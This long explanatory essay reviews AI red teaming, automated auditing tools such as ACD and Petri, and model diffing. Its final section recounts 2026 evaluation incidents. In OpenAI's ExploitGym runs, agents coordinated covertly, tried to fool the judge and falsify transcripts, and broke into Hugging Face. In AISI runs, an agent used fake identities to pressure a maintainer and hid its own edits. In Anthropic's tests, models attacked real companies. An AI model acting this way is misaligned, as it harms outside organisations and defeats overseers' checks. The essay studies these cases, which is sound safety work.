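In 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan ran a contest in which attackers tried to make 22 models carry out any of 44 listed behaviours, for a prize pool of $171,800. The UK AI Security Institute was the main sponsor and judging partner. Attackers made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded about 62,000 times, or roughly 3%. Because the sponsors had defined success in advance, automated judges could assess most attempts and people could review appeals. But attackers had no reason to report dangerous behaviours that weren't on the list.

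*To Err is AI* (2024) reports that at the 2024 DEF CON event, which no longer used a list, 495 hackers looked for flaws of any kind in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants could use a web page or a testing framework called Inspect. In *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, Shea-Blymyer recalls that Inspect's automated testing greatly helped those who used it.

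Because there was no set target, the organisers needed another way to decide which reports to pay for. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. A panel acting as the vendor judged the reports and paid when a hacker showed that the public documentation needed to change.

That rule lets hackers report harms nobody listed, but it makes the documentation the standard. If the documentation says a model answers advanced chemistry questions, alarming skill at chemistry might count as intended behavior. A bounty for dangerous capabilities would need a different rule, perhaps one that pays for credible evidence that the model helps people cause severe harm, whether or not its developers intended that. The panel would then need people who could judge such evidence.

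In AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, the organisers later offered bounties for showing that existing evaluations were incomplete or contained errors. Of the bounties described here, this one is the most directly relevant to blind spots in threat-model-driven assessment, because it pays people to find what a fixed test leaves out.

### Why results are hard to compare

A developer can't tell whether this year's exercise was more thorough than last year's by counting attacks, as Anthropic's template insults show. Counting hours doesn't work either, since one virologist may learn more about a biological risk in a day than a thousand hobbyists in a month. Software engineers have compared scripted and unscripted testing in controlled trials, but the three exercises above weren't a controlled comparison, because they differed in testers, time, access and scoring.

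Small changes in the brief also affect how often attacks succeed. In their 2026 simulations, in which AI attackers stood in for people, Feffer and colleagues found that naming a different area of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for switching to a different target model. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% of the time when they didn't, although the templates also differed in other ways. Human testers may respond differently. Still, a drop in successful attacks from one year to the next could result from a rewritten brief as easily as from a safer model.

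Scoring adds more uncertainty. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then applied eight common automated scorers to the same 1,040 replies from two of Meta's Llama models. OpenAI's moderation tool rated the newer model as easier to attack, with a success rate of 7.7% against 3.5% for the older one. Another scorer tended to rate the older model as easier to attack, and a human reader found little difference. The eight scorers agreed on nearly 90% of the replies, but successful attacks were rare enough that the remaining disagreements could change the ranking.

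The human reader in that study was one of the researchers, and ran into the same limit as Anthropic's crowd. Someone who programs can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. In biology or chemistry, a tester without the right expertise could dismiss a working protocol or raise the alarm over nonsense. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in organisations that specialise in the relevant field. Specialists can still overlook risks outside their field, and a team of virologists may never think to test whether a model can manipulate a bank clerk.

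### Is red teaming "security theater"?

In 2024 Feffer and colleagues argued that companies and policymakers were treating red teaming as a cure for every AI risk, and that this came close to "security theater", a show of protection that mostly reassures people. A 2023 US executive order mentioned red teaming eight times, but its definition left open who should do the testing, which harms they should look for and how to act on the results.

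Their case studies partly supported the charge. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, yet none led the developer to withhold the model. Only half led to published examples of the findings, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether anyone had fixed the problems. Feffer and colleagues also noted that a company's own team may never recommend blocking a release because of a conflict of interest, while outsiders who might recommend it can't enforce it.

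Of the 104 research papers in the survey, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with harms that the survey treated as unacceptable in any setting, such as leaking private data.

One proposal is a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. The questions cover the threat model, the team's likely blind spots, the resources available, who will see the report and who must fix the problems it describes. Organisers can answer that they are looking for a broad range of problems, which leaves room for exploration, but they must state how broad or narrow the search was.

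One reply is that, in every one of the same case studies, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Microsoft's testers accept that some scepticism is healthy, but defend red teaming as a way to get beyond benchmarks and see how real products fail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) agrees with the critics that red teaming is only a small part of what safety requires, and objects that current efforts focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models. Practice has also improved somewhat. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* called the 2024 DEF CON event's attention to process and rigour a step in the right direction.

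Better testing procedures don't settle whether findings will have consequences. OpenAI published detailed scoring criteria for its gpt-oss challenge, and Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, praised the challenge for inviting outsiders but asked which findings would lead to changes and who would choose them. Paying only for novel flaws also gives testers little reason to check whether a developer has dealt with known ones, such as models producing child sexual abuse material.

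The charge that red teaming is theatre is strongest when a company cites red teaming as proof that a model is safe, but much weaker when the aim is to find problems, which all three exercises did. It is less clear whether developers act on what testers find. Feffer and colleagues describe one group that got ChatGPT to reveal its training data and told OpenAI 90 days before publishing. OpenAI changed the product only after the paper came out.

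## How AI models are used to explore other models

Human explorers are scarce and expensive, and crowds tend to repeat themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did with insults written from templates. Researchers have therefore tried using AI models instead, which can write thousands of probes for a few hundred dollars.

In most of these systems, an *auditor model* creates the probes, a *tested model* responds to them, and a *judge model* scores the result. One model can fill several of these roles.

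Some developers present such systems as a way to find "unknown unknowns", meaning abilities or behaviours that nobody thought to look for. That would fill the largest gap in threat-model-driven assessment. But what the auditor finds still depends heavily on what steers it.

### Automated Capability Discovery, step by step

Automated Capability Discovery, or ACD, leaves its auditor unusually free. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, tell the auditor to write varied tasks that could reveal surprising abilities or failures. They don't name a harm, a subject or a skill. The system then runs a loop:

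1. The researchers start an archive with a few trivial tasks, such as repeating the sentence "Hello, world!"
2. The program draws a sample from the archive. It shows the auditor the full code of one task that the tested model solved, plus summaries of others.
3. The auditor proposes a new *task family* and writes it as Python code. The code holds two tasks of the same kind, the instructions, and a scoring function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If there is a single right answer, the function checks for it directly. For something like a short story, it passes the answer to a judge model.
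4. The program tries the draft on the tested model and shows the auditor the result. The auditor can revise the draft up to five times to fix bugs, close loopholes or change the difficulty.
5. Another model turns a description of the family into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The program uses these numbers to find the five closest families in the archive. GPT-4o then decides whether the new family is "interestingly new" beside them, and the program discards it if not.
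6. The tested model attempts each surviving task five times, reasoning step by step before it answers. It passes if it succeeds at least 60% of the time.
7. The family enters the archive with its result, and the loop returns to step 2.

The auditor can therefore build on earlier discoveries, while the novelty check stops it from submitting the same puzzle a thousand times.

### What ACD found in GPT-4o

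In the main experiment, GPT-4o served as auditor, tested model and judge. After 5,000 rounds, 1,330 task families had passed the novelty check, and a clustering program sorted them into 25 groups. The run cost $450. Lu and colleagues put this at about $0.10 a task, but that is the cost per round. Each family that passed the novelty check cost about $0.34, still far less than a human tester would charge. At the end of the run, about 20% of proposals still counted as new.

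Paid reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also marked GPT-4o's answers, and Lu and colleagues compared these marks with those of the automated judge. The judge's *F1 score* was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where precision (P) is the share of answers the judge passed that the reviewers also passed, and recall (R) is the share of answers the reviewers passed that the judge also passed.

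The F1 score of 0.86 overstates how well ACD's automated scoring matched human judgment. F1 tends to be high when most answers are good and the judge passes most of them, and the automated scoring passed GPT-4o on roughly nine tasks in ten. If people accepted three-quarters of the answers, a judge that accepted every one would also score 0.86. ACD's scoring leaned towards passing wrong answers, and it agreed least with people on tasks they rated very difficult. People passed far fewer answers as tasks got harder, while the automated pass rate barely changed. The scoring is least reliable on hard tasks, where a dangerous ability is most likely to appear.

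The discoveries were mostly small. GPT-4o got a chain of three sums wrong and did not follow the last of three instructions for rewriting a sentence. It also wrote a decent riddle about gravity and sensible rules for a card game.

Even the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight need checking. One task asks for a description of a solid object from three flat views. The object is 7 units tall in the front view and 5 in the side view, so no such object exists, but GPT-4o described a pyramid with a height of 3 and a "total height" of 5. Another task is a logic riddle about five neighbours, which Lu and colleagues call a variant they couldn't find online. Their version is almost word for word the "zebra puzzle", which has circulated since the 1960s, so GPT-4o may have remembered the answer. Newer models would probably make better judges than GPT-4o, but the researchers who picked these examples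 also missed these problems.

None of the 25 groups concerned anything dangerous. The largest mixed creative writing with logic puzzles, and others covered music, recipes, contracts and jokes. This is little evidence about whether GPT-4o was safe, because nobody had told the auditor to look for danger, and the tested model could only write a single reply, with no tools and nothing to attack. Lu and colleagues suggest that ACD might one day reveal a new way around a model's safeguards, but they don't report finding one.

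### Searches that start from a chosen behaviour

Most other designs give the auditor less freedom. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), an early example from Anthropic, people chose a behaviour and a language model wrote questions to test for it. The simplest were yes/no questions. The researchers produced 154 datasets this way, and crowdworkers agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels.

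Unexpectedly, larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer back to them, and more training on human feedback made models express a stronger wish to avoid being shut down. However, people had still chosen which questions to ask. The results also concern what models say they want, which is weak evidence of how they would act and no evidence of their capabilities.

Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) uses a grid to guide its search for attacks. One side lists types of risk, such as fraud or violence, and the other lists styles of attack, such as role play. Each cell holds the most effective attack found so far. A model rewrites an existing attack to fit a particular cell, and a second model judges whether the new version is more effective than the one already there.

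The grid keeps the attacks varied, because even a very good role-play attack about fraud can fill only one cell. It also limits the search to the risks listed in its rows. Lu and colleagues criticize automated red teaming in general on similar grounds. They say it broadens existing safety checks but can't create tasks that would reveal a completely unknown ability.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has studied how to find the prompt that brings out a particular behaviour. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train an *investigator*, a model that receives a description of the target behaviour and writes a prompt to produce it.

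The training starts by running conversations backwards. Li and colleagues collect ordinary prompts and the tested model's responses, then train the investigator to guess each prompt from its response. Next they reward prompts that make the desired response more likely. At this point some investigators settle on one cheap trick, such as ordering the model to repeat the target sentence. Further rounds of training therefore penalise prompts that resemble earlier ones. Overall, the investigator tries to maximise:

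R + β₁H(p) − β₂H(p, m)

R is the average log-probability that the tested model assigns to the desired response. H(p) measures how varied the investigator's prompts are. H(p, m) rises as the tested model assigns lower probability to those prompts, so subtracting it discourages gibberish. The two β values weight variety and fluency.

The investigator models got harmful responses from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on every item in a subset of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and from the larger Llama 3.3 70B on 98% of items. They also made models state falsehoods 85% of the time. A tester with a threat model could use this method to check whether a model's refusals hide a dangerous ability. But an investigator model searches only for ways to elicit a behaviour that a person or a list has already specified.

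Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched more widely in *WeirdChat*. They used automated techniques to elicit more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour, which Transluce published as a catalogue in July. They observe that as models improve, surprising behaviours become harder to find and often appear only after widespread use.

In the other project, Anthropic looks for failures of a model's character that would occur in real use. One of its algorithms samples from categories of user queries related to the one that has produced the worst failures so far. Both algorithms tested found violations more efficiently than drawing categories at random from normal use. This makes rare failures easier to find, but somebody must first define what a failure of character is.

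### Petri

Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, is among the most widely used of these systems. Anthropic released it publicly in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A search begins with a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation to explore. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* gives the example of an auditor model that plays a user at the start of a manic episode and tries to get the tested model to support reckless plans. As it improvises, the auditor can invent a company, write the tested model's instructions, create imaginary tools and make up their results. If one approach isn't working, it can go back several turns and try another. A judge model then scores each transcript for traits such as deception and flattery, and people read the ones that look most worrying.

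Anthropic ran the first release's 111 seeds on 14 models. According to Anthropic, the models deceived users on their own initiative, undermined oversight and cooperated with misuse. Several also tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional organisations they worked for.

Anthropic already knew about the whistleblowing from testing Claude 4, but Petri let researchers vary the situation and see what affected the behaviour. Models reported much less often when their instructions didn't encourage them to act independently. Some tried to blow the whistle even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the sea. Anthropic suspects that the models were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

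Most of the traits Petri scores, including whistleblowing, are propensities. The tools in a Petri conversation are usually imaginary, so a model that "breaks into" a server has shown that it is willing to, but not that it could break into a real one. Petri's transcripts are therefore more useful for finding dangerous capabilities to investigate than for measuring them.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and tried to make the conversations more realistic. It used two auditor models and three judges, which gave 1,086 scores for each tested model. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds could provoke a given behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary".

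A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. To make its tests more realistic, Anthropic rewrote many seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor before the tested model sees them. Together, the two changes produced a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested. But they also led the auditor to bury its temptations among mundane documents, and some models never noticed them. A lower score could therefore mean that a model had either resisted a temptation or missed it.

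In later work on coding tasks, Anthropic asked a judge model to pick the more realistic of two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit about 50% of the time. The judge picked it 4.6% of the time, and 32.8% when the auditor had real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work with.

*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the release of Petri 3.0 in May. Anthropic hopes that handing the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, will make results look more neutral. The new version works with Bloom, a companion tool that measures one chosen behaviour in depth, and has an add-on that runs tests inside the software a model would really use.

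People direct Petri more than they direct ACD. Petri's developers come up with situations by brainstorming, studying real incidents and talking to colleagues, and they include far-fetched ideas that might matter only for future models. This human direction makes Petri more likely to find something worrying, and ties it more closely to worries that people already have.

### Comparing a new model with an old one

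Evaluators who know the previous model well can also steer a search by concentrating on how the new model differs from it, much as a programmer reviews only the edited lines of a program. Researchers call this *model diffing*.

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In one of the methods they tested, a language model noted how each pair of answers differed, and a program grouped similar notes. Another model then summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model uses more tables". A judge checked the hypotheses against answers to 500 prompts that the search hadn't used.

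This revealed undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Kempf and colleagues confirmed both changes by counting, but neither is dangerous.

A fixed set of prompts can miss rare differences between models, so researchers at Google DeepMind built an agent that writes its own prompts, compares two models' answers and follows up on anything odd. The agent must start by assuming that the models are identical, and it has up to ten turns to find strong evidence that they aren't. When the researchers secretly gave it the same model twice, it rarely reported a difference.

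The team ran the agent 50 times on each of several pairs of Gemini models and had another model choose the three most interesting findings for each pair. One newer model tended to use a different algorithm for computing Fibonacci numbers. Another kept naming the hero of its short stories Elias Thorne. The finding closest to a safety concern was that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite sometimes complied with unsafe requests that its predecessor always refused. That deserves a follow-up, but it concerns the model's safeguards rather than its capabilities, and an ordinary refusal test would probably have caught it.

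Evaluators who can see inside both models have more options. The interpretability company Goodfire proposes exaggerating the effect of the latest training. Before a language model writes each word (more exactly, each *token*, a word or part of one), it gives every candidate a score. Goodfire's method replaces the new model's scores with:

amplified = after + α(after − before)

"Before" and "after" are the model's scores before and after the training, and the positive number α sets the degree of exaggeration. If training made some unwanted behaviour slightly more likely, the amplified model should show it much more often, so testers might see it in a small sample. Other researchers compare the models' internal activity directly. In work published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, this comparison identified internal features linked to behaviour that researchers had deliberately hidden in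 a model.

Comparing a new model with an older one also has a limitation: it doesn't reveal dangerous abilities that both models share. The method therefore depends on how well evaluators know the older model.

### Do these systems find unknown unknowns?

AI models sometimes find behaviours in other models that nobody asked them to look for. In 2025, Anthropic described an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for concerning behaviour, without a list of behaviours to find. When Anthropic used it on Claude 4, the agent helped reveal what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state, in which conversations drift towards mystical language. A threat model would probably not have included this state, which seems unlikely to harm anyone.

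For a stricter test, researchers can plant a behaviour in a model and see whether an automated search finds it.

| Tested by | Planted behaviour | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ten different behaviours | Agent holding many conversations | Found seven |
| Anthropic | A goal the model was trained to hide | One investigating agent | Succeeded in 13% of attempts |
| Anthropic | The same hidden goal | Many agents pooling their findings | Succeeded in 42% of attempts |
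| Kempf and colleagues | Risky financial advice | Comparison on ordinary prompts | Found |
| Kempf and colleagues | Assuming that the user is a woman | Comparison on ordinary prompts | Missed |
| Google DeepMind | Assuming that the user is a woman | Agent writing its own prompts | Missed |

Seven out of ten is a good result for an agent that didn't know what to look for, though people had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. The investigating agents often failed because they fixed on an early hypothesis, as human investigators also do. Pooling the findings of many agents helped because they didn't all fix on the same hypothesis.

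The two searches that missed the assumption about gender both found real differences, such as shorter and plainer answers, but these were side effects of the training that planted the assumption. Google DeepMind attributes the misses to the model used in the test, arguing that the side effects were more noticeable than the planted behaviour. That's a fair point about the experiment, but the same problem could arise in practice, because a real model with a dangerous new ability will also differ from its predecessor in many harmless ways. Kempf and colleagues found that the assumption rarely appeared in answers to their prompts, so no method that relied on those answers could have detected it.

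Researchers had also already thought of all these behaviours. Anthropic concedes that planted behaviours may not resemble those in real models.

#### What the auditor can imagine

An auditor model's knowledge limits the tests it can propose. ACD provides good evidence of how much this matters. Three shorter runs with GPT-4o as auditor, each starting from a different random seed, covered much the same subjects. Lu and colleagues present this as a strength because it gives each tested model a stable "signature". But the signature depends partly on the auditor. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as auditor, with GPT-4o still the tested model, the search produced 2,873 new task families in 46 groups. Many concerned subjects that GPT-4o had hardly covered as auditor, such as quantum biology and alien languages. There were 43 families on synthetic biology and AI ethics and 28 on the design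 of cryptographic systems.

Lu and colleagues sensibly conclude that evaluators should use several auditors. They also expect stronger models to explore better, which seems likely given how far models have advanced since GPT-4o. Several auditors will help less if they share a blind spot, and models trained on much the same text may well share one. Safety training could create another, because a model that has learned to avoid discussing pathogens may also avoid inventing hard tasks about them. Evaluators may therefore need an auditor without the usual refusals.

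Auditing is hardest when the tested model can do something no available auditor understands. For example, an auditor that had never trained on genetic data might not test for the kind of biological insight that Barnett and Thiergart imagine. In its account of Petri, Anthropic acknowledges more generally that using current AI systems as auditors places "fundamental limits" on the tests.

#### What the judge can recognise

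A probe is useful only if the judge model assesses the answer correctly. Lu and colleagues argue that recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one. This is true of a Sudoku, and of an ExploitGym attack, which succeeds if it captures the secret string. It's much less true of instructions for growing a virus, because a judge model can check whether they look plausible, but finding out whether they work may require laboratory tests.

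Anthropic uses three judge models on each Petri transcript, which protects against the quirks of any one model but not against mistakes they share. Kempf and colleagues want people to check any hypothesis with serious consequences by hand. Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce says in a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, that many of the behaviours that turn up have no agreed standard of good behaviour to compare them with. Transluce therefore has a model draft detailed criteria and asks human experts to criticise them.

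#### New doesn't mean dangerous

ACD keeps a task if it differs from the tasks already in the archive, so a harmless task can pass as easily as a dangerous one. Lu and colleagues tried to narrow the results to surprising tasks, but crowdworkers called about 37% of the tasks surprising, which was far too many to be useful. When the researchers asked a model to predict what people would find surprising, it flagged trivial successes and missed failures that the researchers found striking, so they ended up choosing the examples themselves.

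How often a behaviour appears is no better as a guide. In the model that Kempf and colleagues studied for risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice was right every time it applied, but applied to only 3.4% of test prompts. A reader who ranked the findings by frequency could easily have put answer length first.

Developers can tell the judge to rank findings by danger, as Petri does when it scores transcripts for deception or cooperation with misuse. But they then have to define what counts as dangerous, which brings back part of the threat model that exploration was meant to avoid. This still seems worthwhile, because developers can give the judge a broad test of harm, such as "would this help someone hurt many people?", without knowing in advance which abilities it will find.

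None of the searches described here has revealed a previously unknown ability to cause severe harm. Their developers mostly make more modest claims than the phrase "unknown unknowns" suggests. Lu and colleagues recommend ACD as a supplement to existing safety tests. Anthropic defends Petri's rough scores as a way to decide where to look next, and argues that a single transcript of bad behaviour deserves investigation whatever the average scores are. The Google DeepMind team calls its agent a proof of concept, and suggests next using such a tool to find and fix a safety-relevant behaviour in a real model.

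## Dangerous behaviour found while testing for something else

The most serious surprises of 2026 came from ordinary cybersecurity tests, not from testers exploring freely or from auditor models. Each test had a set task and a score, but some AI agents strayed from the task and attacked real organisations. These attacks were *unplanned findings*, which are dangerous abilities or behaviours that appear in a test designed to measure something else.

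OpenAI reported a mild example in September 2024, in the system card for its o1 models. It gave o1-preview a hacking exercise that required breaking into another machine to read a secret string, but a bug stopped that machine from starting. While looking for the cause, the model found a control system that OpenAI had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the target that output the string. A scorer that checked only the string would have recorded a success, although o1-preview never exploited the flaw the exercise was about. OpenAI called the behaviour benign, but noted that the model had gathered extra resources when its goal proved impossible.

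### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark in which a model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. To measure the most its models could do, it switched off the filters that block hacking in its products and let many agents work for days. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but all of them could fetch software from the same package server.

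On 8 July, agents worked out how to leave messages for one another on that server. The best account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

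Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as set, because the flaw they had to use didn't give control of the target. Within hours they worked out how the benchmark generated its secret strings, so they could have submitted correct answers straight away. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the benchmark's AI judge to disqualify them for not using the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents therefore worked together on ways to fool the judge. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify their own transcripts and find out how the scoring worked.

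That last project led them to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into its systems using flaws they had discovered and login details that people had left exposed online. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

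OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to copy, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how to trick the scorer. METR's explanation seems more likely, because the agents could already produce the right strings and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI received a security alert about unusual account activity on its research systems, where agents in other runs were by then attacking OpenAI itself. Investigators traced the activity to ExploitGym and, on 20 July, found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI announced its models' involvement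 on 21 July.

ExploitGym's score would have shown none of this. OpenAI hadn't included the AI judge in its version of the test, so an agent that submitted the string it had worked out would have passed. An agent that spent days attacking Hugging Face and then ran out of time would have failed, as would one that got stuck on the original problem. The attack's main coordinators had all stopped running by early 12 July, probably before they could submit anything.

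### The warnings in May and June

OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. On 8 May, during training, an agent that couldn't reach the files it needed tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server, and an OpenAI team had seen both the message board and some of the forbidden connections. Agents kept using the server in this way.

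On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before, but OpenAI discovered this only after the agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the route the agents had used and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents had a new message board running the next day.

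OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents weren't aware of the message board or its significance at the time. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to act earlier. Its staff seem to have treated the July outage mainly as a security flaw to patch, though it was also evidence of what the models could do and were inclined to do.

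The delay may also have made the models' behaviour worse. The research model had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were available. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded models for probing their surroundings, and that this probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

### The UK institute's hacking exercise

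The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was trying to compare two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the models open internet access, since a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the total overstates how widespread the behaviour was.

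That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also posted public offers to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

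AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. Staff began examining the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and had stopped every run within an hour. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days. It might have lasted longer if the agent had used a less conspicuous connection.

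Each run's result, which recorded only whether the agent solved the challenge, was enough to compare the two ranges but wouldn't have revealed that an agent had invented people to deceive a stranger.

AISI urges caution in interpreting the incident. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, because it hadn't thought that models with safety training needed such instructions. The settings were also far more permissive than those ordinary users get. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it thought they were part of a fictional scenario.

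For all these reasons, 10 in 122 is a poor guide to how often agents would do this elsewhere. But the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, because it also occurred in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. AISI's figures imply that 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs included an unsanctioned action, compared with 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The runs weren't fully independent, because agents picked up where earlier ones had left off, and this may account for part of the gap between the models.

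### Anthropic's search through old tests

Anthropic's cases came from hacking exercises it used to measure the ability of new Claude models before release. Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra, built the exercises. Each one set up a fictional scenario in which the model had to retrieve a secret string from another machine. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

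Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what three models did with that access. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and broke into that company's systems. In the four runs where this happened, it obtained login details and several hundred rows of the company's data, and each time it continued after recognising that the company was real.

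Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, including one at a security company, and Mythos 5 used stolen credentials to get into that company's database. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 potential targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

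Anthropic had received no alerts about any of these attacks. It began reviewing 141,006 old test runs on 23 July, because of OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier, and identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The review also missed a case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company found a set it hadn't searched. The transcripts showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incidents of similar severity.

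As with the other tests, the score depended on whether the model retrieved the string. A model that broke into a real company but found no string there would have scored no better than one that never got past the first password, so someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that Claude was bad at hacking.

#### How Anthropic changed its mind

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to a failure in setting up the tests than to misbehaviour by its models. Claude had kept writing that the internet it could see was part of a simulation, which seemed reasonable for a model that had been told it was offline. By September, Anthropic had decided it should have been slower to accept what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

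Researchers edited the evidence in Mythos 5's transcript and restarted the model from different points. Stronger signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

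Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and had pursued its task recklessly. In the most reassuring of the three cases, the internal model had stopped of its own accord, but when researchers reran it, it usually continued the attack.

### Why these tests produced surprises

Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. OpenAI's models never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Faulty or unreachable targets also contributed to the AISI and Anthropic cases. METR had already reported in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks.

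Anthropic later tested this directly with a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by breaking the rules. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs.

Testers can't simply remove the impossible tasks, because it isn't always obvious which tasks are impossible and which are only very hard, and a benchmark without very hard tasks soon saturates. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw, but nobody has a complete list of them.

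Long runs gave agents time to try other routes, whereas a model answering a multiple-choice quiz can do little except choose an answer. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. The runs behind Anthropic's incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Agents also had more freedom than they would in a product. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, whereas in Anthropic's tests they had it by mistake, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. In every case the testers had switched off filters that would normally block hacking. In early experiments, when OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its coding product, the tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level.

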